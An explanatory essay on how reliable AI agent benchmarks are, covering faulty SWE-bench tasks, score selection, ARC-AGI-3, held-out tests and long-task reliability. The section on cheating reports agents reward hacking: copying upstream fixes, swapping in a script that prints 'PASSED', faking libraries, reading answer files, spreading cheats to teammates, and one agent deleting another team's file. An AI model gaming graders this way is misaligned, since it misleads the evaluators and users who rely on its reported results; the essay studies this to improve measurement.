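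Another sign is a model that does well only on the famous tests. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biotechnology company LatchBio ran Kimi K3 on its own biology tasks. The model matched GPT-5.6 on coding benchmarks, but on most of the biology tasks it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. This gap alone proves little, since a model can be better at programming than at biology. More tellingly, Kimi K3 kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its reasoning guessing what the task's author wanted. LatchBio had not noticed this in any other model.

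### Choosing the version with the best score

A score can rise without any training for the test if the developer uses the score to choose what to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and each would succeed on 60% of similar tasks in the long run. On a list of 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

If the scores of 20 equally good versions vary independently, the highest will be about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate on average. The chosen version therefore scores about 64%, four points above its true rate. With 100 versions, the highest score would be between 65% and 66%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because versions of one model fail many of the same tasks. Even so, four points is two thirds of the industry's six-month gain in the best SWE-bench Verified score.

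Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Even without such a campaign, a team that compares two training methods every week and keeps the one with the higher benchmark score will, after a year, have fitted its methods to that benchmark. Readers could correct for this selection if they knew how many versions a developer had tried, but announcements rarely include the number.

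### Faulty tasks

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests pass only if the solution is written in one particular way. One task's tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests check for requirements that are missing from the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two other faults that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

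An agent that relied only on the descriptions was therefore unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Close to that ceiling, memory can raise a score more easily than skill. Even a better programmer cannot know from the description that the function must be called `get_annotation`, but a model that has seen the original fix may know. OpenAI found evidence that models did pass more often for this reason, which means that contamination and faulty tasks make each other worse.

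OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects, as a replacement. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, after another audit, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. A score of 80% is still possible because a broken task can be too easy. According to the human reviewers, the most common fault was tests that let incomplete work pass, which affected 9.4% of the benchmark.

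In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded another 89, leaving 642. AI agents searched for suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the agents' findings. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve it from the new text alone.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
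|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment affects the result | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
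| Other | 15 | 6 | |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, overstates the share that gave wrong results. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer unrelated tests, and the 15 repairs under "other" fixed no fault. OpenAI's 30% is probably closer to the share of tasks with a fault that mattered.

Most of the faults in the table made correct work fail, which suggests that benchmarks can understate agents' ability as well as overstate it. In one task, the agent had to write code that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", and none of them passed. After the engineers added a phrase about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems in their comparison passed.

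On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of 11 systems solved 87.2%. The rise from 80.3% partly reflects an easier test, because the engineers removed 89 tasks and made the instructions for many others more explicit. The team looked for faults in the tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so it was less likely to find faults that affected only other models. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that some models may still be passing tasks from memory, since the original fixes are older than the models.

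### Passing by cheating

Agents can also pass by exploiting the grader or finding the answer during the run, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent gets information it would not have in the real setting. Unlike ordinary contamination, which happens in training, this happens during the test.

Agents had several ways to cheat on the original SWE-Bench Pro. While preparing the second version, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The grader also ran in the same environment as the agent, so a script could get full marks without changing the source code by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Some agents that could not download a library made a fake one, and the grader accepted it. The second version blocks internet access and grades agents'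 changes in a fresh copy of the environment, so fakes outside the submitted changes have no effect.

An agent that cheats on a task may still be able to solve it unaided. When the team blocked GitHub, the model still succeeded in 237 of the 351 cases where it had copied a solution. The other 114, about a third, would have counted as successes even though the model could not repeat them on its own.

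On cybersecurity exercises, cheating inflated scores more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 tasks. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test software's files. A strict warning lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in only 0.3% of the records. Newer models, different internet access or closer reading of the records could each explain part of the difference.

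Some models cheat much more often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

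These rates limit what a raw success rate can tell us. If S is the share of runs that pass and c is the share in which the agent cheats, then the share that pass without cheating must lie between

S − c (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of S and 1 − c.

At the lower limit, every run with cheating passes. At the upper limit, as many of them as possible fail. Here is what the measured rates would mean for agents that all had a raw success rate of 80%:

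| | Runs with cheating | Runs that pass without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 79.2% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 75.9% to 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 29.1% to 49.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 17.2% to 37.2% |

Four agents with the same raw score could therefore have done very different amounts of honest work. The calculation is only an illustration, because an agent's rate of cheating depends on the task. Gray Swan's scenarios also include behavior other than tricking a grader. In one that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

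A model that cheats often can also be very capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the known tricks no longer worked. Its raw score on an unprotected test would still be hard to interpret, because nobody could tell which tasks it had solved without cheating.

Whether an agent cheats also depends on its instructions and on other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A single cheat can therefore affect many results when agents share their work, so evaluators can't treat those results as independent.

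Some benchmarks now check how agents passed. Terminal-Bench requires submitters to include a full record of every passing run and gives a score of zero to any run with reward hacking, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*. This corrects the success rate only for the cheating that reviewers find. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automatic monitor to detect cheating and treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

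### Public code with new tasks

Public source material does not always lead to contamination. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had professional engineers write 284 new tasks based on 18 public software projects. In some tasks the agent answers questions about the code, and in others it writes tests or reorganises the code without changing what it does. The researchers compared the agents' work on the 160 test-writing and reorganising tasks with the reference solutions, and found no clear evidence that the agents had copied or remembered those solutions.

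The likely reason is that the engineers wrote the tasks and solutions themselves, so models had no published fixes to memorise. SWE-bench took its problems and solutions from the projects' public history. If this explanation is right, a score can still be meaningful when a model knows the project well, as a human programmer might. The best agent succeeded on only 43.5% of the SWE Atlas tasks, which is also consistent with no answers having leaked, though hard tasks alone could explain the low score.

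Comparing finished work with a reference solution can miss an agent that remembers the main idea but writes it differently. Raghavendra and colleagues have published all the tasks, so their result applies to the models they tested, not to models trained later.

Old test sets can still be useful for agents that score well below the top. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the four best systems are too close to separate, even on a selection of 51 harder tasks, but there is a large gap on those tasks lower in the ranking. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, although the two do equally well on the other 591 tasks. Dan and colleagues also suggest using the full set to check whether new versions of an agent have lost abilities. If a new version fails a task that almost every recent system solves, its developers have a specific fault to look for, regardless of how well the overall score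 measures general ability.

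## Tests on tasks the agent has not seen

A held-out test removes the simplest way to inflate a score, because a model can't have memorized solutions that nobody has published. How well the score predicts performance on other tasks depends on what was new in the test. Handling a new airline conversation under a familiar policy requires much less generalization than handling an airline whose rules the agent has to work out for itself.

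### Four kinds of held-out test

Some tests use new items of a known type. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation published some of the puzzles and kept others private for official scores. A good score on the private puzzles is evidence that a system can solve other puzzles like these.

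However, a developer can earn that score by training on imitations of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest test, describes the method. A model writes and solves similar puzzles, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this for up to millions of puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how it learned it. A model with only 4 billion parameters won the foundation's 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with the help of artificially generated puzzles.

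Evaluators can also write or collect tasks after a model's training has ended, as Chen and colleagues did to check whether their disguised software projects were harder. The model then can't have memorised the solutions, even if they are public. This protection lasts only until the next model is trained, and an agent with web access may find a published solution. Scores are also hard to compare over time, because newer tasks may be harder or easier than older ones.

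Researchers who train their own agents can leave out a whole type of task, as the XLand team did with some of its games. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so they keep the type of task secret instead. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must pick the best move in each. Epoch AI doesn't reveal which game it is, so developers can't prepare for it. Success suggests that a model's skill carries over to a task nobody specifically trained it for. But the model's training data may still have included a great deal about the well-known game.

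The most demanding tests withhold the rules as well. The agent must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, so success is evidence of how well it learns, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. Such a test misleads if its hidden rules follow conventions the model has met in thousands of other games, because the agent then has less to discover. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of this kind, rose from 0.5% to 100% in under eight months.

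### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 environments, each a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Nothing happens until the agent acts. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The agent is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to play or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what it has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on ideas that almost everyone has, such as gravity and the persistence of objects.

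Twenty-five games are public and only demonstrate the format. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the developers' servers. The last 55 are fully private and are used in a competition between open-source programs. The foundation gave the private games largely different mechanics from the public ones because it thought the public and private puzzles in its earlier tests were too similar.

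To check that people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidates at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game once, with roughly 20 minutes to finish. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. The foundation's reported human score of 100% means only that every game is solvable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

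An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level that it completes,

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 115%,

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without losing points.

In the paper's example, a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI system takes 100. The system scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. If it had taken 20 actions, it would have scored 25%. Without the squaring, that 25% would have been 50%, which the designers considered too generous. On the official leaderboard, the evaluators stop an agent after five times the human number of actions, so they would stop this system after 50 actions and it would score nothing.

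Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human figure on the first three levels and never completes the fourth scores

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

The benchmark score is the average over all 55 games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. An agent could score about that by doing as well as people on the first level of four five-level games and completing nothing else.

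### The rise from 0.5% to 100%

The scores below are for the semi-private games. The later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
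| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The same page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its score with the provider adapter, so the scores after it probably come from a similar set-up. Other recent models scored much lower, with Grok 4.7 at 10% in September and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.4% in October.

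Part of the rise comes from the scaffold. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six reasoning settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored far higher with the adapter than at maximum reasoning without it.

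Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had also reached 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* describes this gain as a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so those two scores may come from different sets of games.

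Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not scaffolds built for the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a good reason to exclude such scaffolds. A harness that Duke University researchers developed using three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another game. The provider adapter isn't specific to these games, and it seems fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. The standard harness is better for comparisons with earlier models, although the conditions changed slightly when the foundation tested Claude Opus 4.8. The foundation rewrote the prompt to invite models to keep notes, and it did not retest six earlier models because of the cost (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*).

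A bigger budget explains little of Astra's result, because its runs at lower reasoning settings mostly cost more than its best run and scored lower. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while each attempt by a person cost about $13 plus a $5 bonus for success. All of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's published testing policy, so some earlier models may have had smaller budgets.

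Training on similar games is harder to rule out. Developers had three sample games from July 2025 and 25 from March 2026, enough to start generating imitations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a useful check based on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Claude Opus 5 did better on Witness than Opus 4.8, but the gain was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score went from 1.5% to 30.2%. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Ning suggests that a prominent benchmark attracts the most training effort first and that broader ability follows as researchers add more unusual cases. If that is right, some of Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score reflects training on similar games. The check provides little evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which came later and scored far higher.

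Some of the rise is surely a real gain in ability. The standard harness gave OpenAI's models little help, yet their scores rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for Astra in under six months. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each game's objects, controls and plans in its own compact notation. Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Trial and error would not produce that pattern, and neither would memorization unless the semi-private games had leaked. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

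The best models have become very good at working out small games with fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the real world is more complex and open-ended than these games. The top scores are now so close to 100% that the test can't measure further progress by the best models.

### A held-out test of ordinary work

Most paid work is very different from a puzzle game. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 new software tasks, 76 of which remain private. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote each task as a request to change a project they knew well, and solved it themselves. They weren't allowed to use bugs that had already been fixed publicly.

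The median request is 148 words, but the median solution changes 471 lines of code. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Most tasks start from a version of the code from August or September 2026, so they are almost certainly newer than the models' training data. The agents work offline and can't read the solution or the grader. The team also compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates.

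The grader gives partial credit by checking a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. If a solution lacks something the task's author considers essential, the grader caps its score. For example, with a cap of 0.60, a solution that meets criteria worth 0.85 would get only 0.60. In fourteen tasks, certain violations, such as editing the project's own tests, also reduce the score to zero. Before accepting a task, the team checked that the author's solution scored exactly 1 and the untouched code scored 0. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different valid solution, which guards against the overly narrow tests that spoiled many SWE-bench tasks.

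Seven models attempted each task five times in early October, before the team published any of the tasks.

| | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
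| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The best agents usually complete much of the work, but only about a quarter of their runs earn full credit. Agents also differ in which tasks they fail. On a task about cancelling jobs in the queueing library Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

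Claude Opus 5.5's small lead over GPT-6 Astra depends partly on how the team treated unfinished runs. The team discarded and repeated any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those runs had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5 would have averaged about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra. Zero is too harsh for work that might have earned partial credit, but discarding these runs leaves out failures that users would experience.

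The team selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so a score of 67% doesn't mean that an agent can do two thirds of ordinary programming. The selection also makes it hard to measure the effect of secrecy. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, whose solutions are public, but earned full credit in only 3.8% of its runs on these tasks. Harder tasks and stricter grading could explain most of that gap, and nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty.

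The projects are public, and Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the models were probably trained on the projects' code. The test therefore shows how models handle new work on code they may have seen in training, and a company with a private codebase would need a separate test.

Four of these models also have scores on ARC-AGI-3, and they rank in the same order on both tests. GPT-6 Astra is first, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.0% on ARC-AGI-3), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (3.3%) and Grok 4.6 (2.1%). This is mild evidence that the games measure something useful elsewhere, though four models are a very small sample, and newer, larger models tend to do better on most tests. The gaps between models differ in size across the two tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 31.7 points on the games, but by only 7.5 points on the software tasks.

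### The costs of keeping tasks secret

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tasks, but outsiders can't check private tasks this way. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes per-game results only for its 25 public games, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page notes, so outsiders can't see which private games a model fails or judge whether those games are fair. An academic panel reviews the foundation's methods but not each result. Readers also have to trust the foundation, which has announced five AI labs as sponsors, although its policy gives sponsors no access to private games.

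Publishing a random sample of the tasks would help. If outsiders checked 24 tasks drawn at random from 100 and found no faults, they could be fairly confident that no more than about ten of the 100 were faulty. The 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 can't be used this way, because the foundation deliberately made them different from the private ones. It is also unclear which are harder, since the paper describes the private games as harder, while the foundation's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

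Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer. The foundation requires developers to agree not to keep the tasks, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. In June 2026 it declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept all prompts for 30 days, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The private tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE have already gone through six developers' systems.

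The fully private games are less likely to leak, because the competition programs run without outside services. But this restricts the competition to models that entrants can run themselves, so the strongest commercial models are tested only on the games that are more likely to leak. ARC Prize gave first place in the June round to a program built on Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model.

Private sets also tend to be small, because experts have to write every task and outsiders can't contribute openly. With 55 games, each game counts for 1.8 percentage points, and the foundation runs each set-up only once. Vrdoljak and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from their choice of 100 tasks at plus or minus 3.3 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. It would be larger for the 76 private tasks alone.

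A private set also becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody copies a task, because developers can use their scores on it to choose between versions of a model. ARC Prize lists 19 scores on ARC-AGI-3 from July to November, and GPT-6 Astra alone was tested with 12 combinations of harness and reasoning setting. The foundation refuses to let developers use the test for repeated tuning and plans a new version roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks, but that gap disappears anyway once a model scores close to 100% on both.

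None of these precautions ensures that a task is new to the model. The foundation's designers avoided resemblance to existing video games. They also compared their games with each other by checking whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. But they could not compare the games with everything a commercial model had trained on. Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

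Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of this genre. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. He added that one weak result may be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Results on many more unfamiliar games would help settle the question. So would searching the training data for similar games, but only the developers can do that.

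## Tests on long tasks

A task that is new to an agent can still be short, but much paid work takes a skilled person hours or days. Work of that length gives an agent many more chances to go wrong than a brief conversation about a flight.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, then

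success rate = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 90% of 10-step tasks, about 50% of 70-step tasks and only 5% of 300-step tasks. The number of steps at which success falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which is 69 for this agent and 693 for one that gets 99.9% of steps right. A test made of five-step tasks would barely separate the two, because they would score 95% and 99.5%. On 300-step tasks they would score 5% and 74%.

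The formula leaves out recovery. Programmers run their code, see an error and fix it, and agents can do the same. If an agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, an error rate of 1% does about as much damage as a rate of 0.1% with no repairs. The formula also treats all steps as equally important, although a misspelt comment in a program rarely matters and a deleted file may end the task. And it assumes that one mistake doesn't lead to others.

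That last assumption fails badly in a run that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a project, then copy the project and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if the message had reached Alex, so all 81 turns resulted from the early mistakes.

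Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to its source. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run ended, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents make an early mistake and recover. Many of the systems are older than today's best agents.

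*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. Long runs tend to go either well or disastrously, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

### Why success falls on longer tasks

Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 runs. With a standard scaffold, the models succeeded in 76% of runs on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, and in 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports a much steeper fall in a simulated physical environment, from 93% to 7% for GPT-5-mini and from 96% to 4% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

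These results don't explain the decline. A longer task has more steps, but its steps may also be harder, and earlier work may make later steps harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose separating these causes by testing each stage of a long task on its own. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the simple model predicts that it will complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. An agent that manages 41% has no special difficulty with long tasks. If it manages only 10%, something else is going wrong. They measure the gap as

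horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success),

which is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41 here. A positive residual means that the agent does worse on the whole task than its results on the parts predict, but finding out why takes further experiments.

*ChainSWE* (2026) comes close to such an experiment. It contains 304 bugs from 54 software projects, arranged in 100 chains. In one version of the test, the evaluators apply the correct human fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent starts on the next. In another, the agent works on code that contains its own earlier changes, though it starts a fresh conversation for each bug. Peng and colleagues report that average success per bug was 58.9% when agents started from the corrected code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in the second version, 318 were on bugs that the same system had fixed when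 it started from correct code. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these failures, but it is very unlikely to explain a 22-point drop in the average.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) shows a larger gap that is harder to interpret. Agents score about 80% or more on separate software milestones when each starts from a correct version of the project, but the best score for continuous work on one codebase is 38%. Some of this drop is expected because some milestones depend on earlier ones. If a milestone can succeed only after two others have, and each of the three has an 80% chance, the simple model predicts 51%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this ordinary compounding.

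A small arithmetic test gives the cleanest evidence that length itself can make steps harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B a starting number and lists of numbers to multiply by and add, one pair per step. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. Over eight runs per problem, Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version and 573 of 800 on the long one. The simple model predicts no difference, because those steps are identical.

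In a follow-up experiment, Zhao found that the longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of this effect, and that asking for more answers added little. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of it. Both models are small and did arithmetic in a single reply, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a leading agent with tools.

Shortening the history a model sees can hurt its performance on long tasks. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on simulated tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. When the models saw only a short window of the history and a summary of the current state, their success fell faster with the number of steps than when they saw the full history. Long inputs can distract a model, but the earlier steps also contain information it needs.

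The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how much an agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished work and found that average scores on programming tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while scores on document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a programming task of the same length. Their test software stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which may have added to the decline.

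### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

The current test has 228 tasks, which take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives examples of the longer tasks. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes a programmer about eight hours, and fixing the software that steers a four-wheeled robot when its wheels slip takes about 30 hours.

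METR measures a task's length by paying experienced professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. The professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer and expects someone who already knows the code to be faster.

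The agent then attempts each task several times, usually with a program as the grader, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the success rate is one half. The curve depends on the ratio t/h, so doubling the length of a task has the same effect on the odds of success at one hour as at ten. The fit also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate.

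The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one without talking to the others. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. An agent that solves 99% of the one-hour problems has about one chance in 23,000 of getting all 1,000 right, but its 990 or so correct answers would still be useful. In a connected task, an early failure can make the rest of the work worthless.

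### From 50% to 99%

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12.0 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. An analysis that METR published in March 2026 gives 11 hours 59 minutes for the 50% horizon. These two points determine the whole curve. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is

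tₚ = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. With times in minutes, this gives

70 = 720 × (1/4)^(1/β)

1/β = ln(720 / 70) / ln 4 ≈ 1.68,

so β is about 0.59. For 99%, the term in brackets is 1/99:

t₉₉ = 720 × (1/99)^1.68 ≈ 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds.

On this curve, an agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than 20 seconds.

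METR has good reasons not to report 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than it now has in total and matches the rule of three for a 1% failure rate. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the set. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

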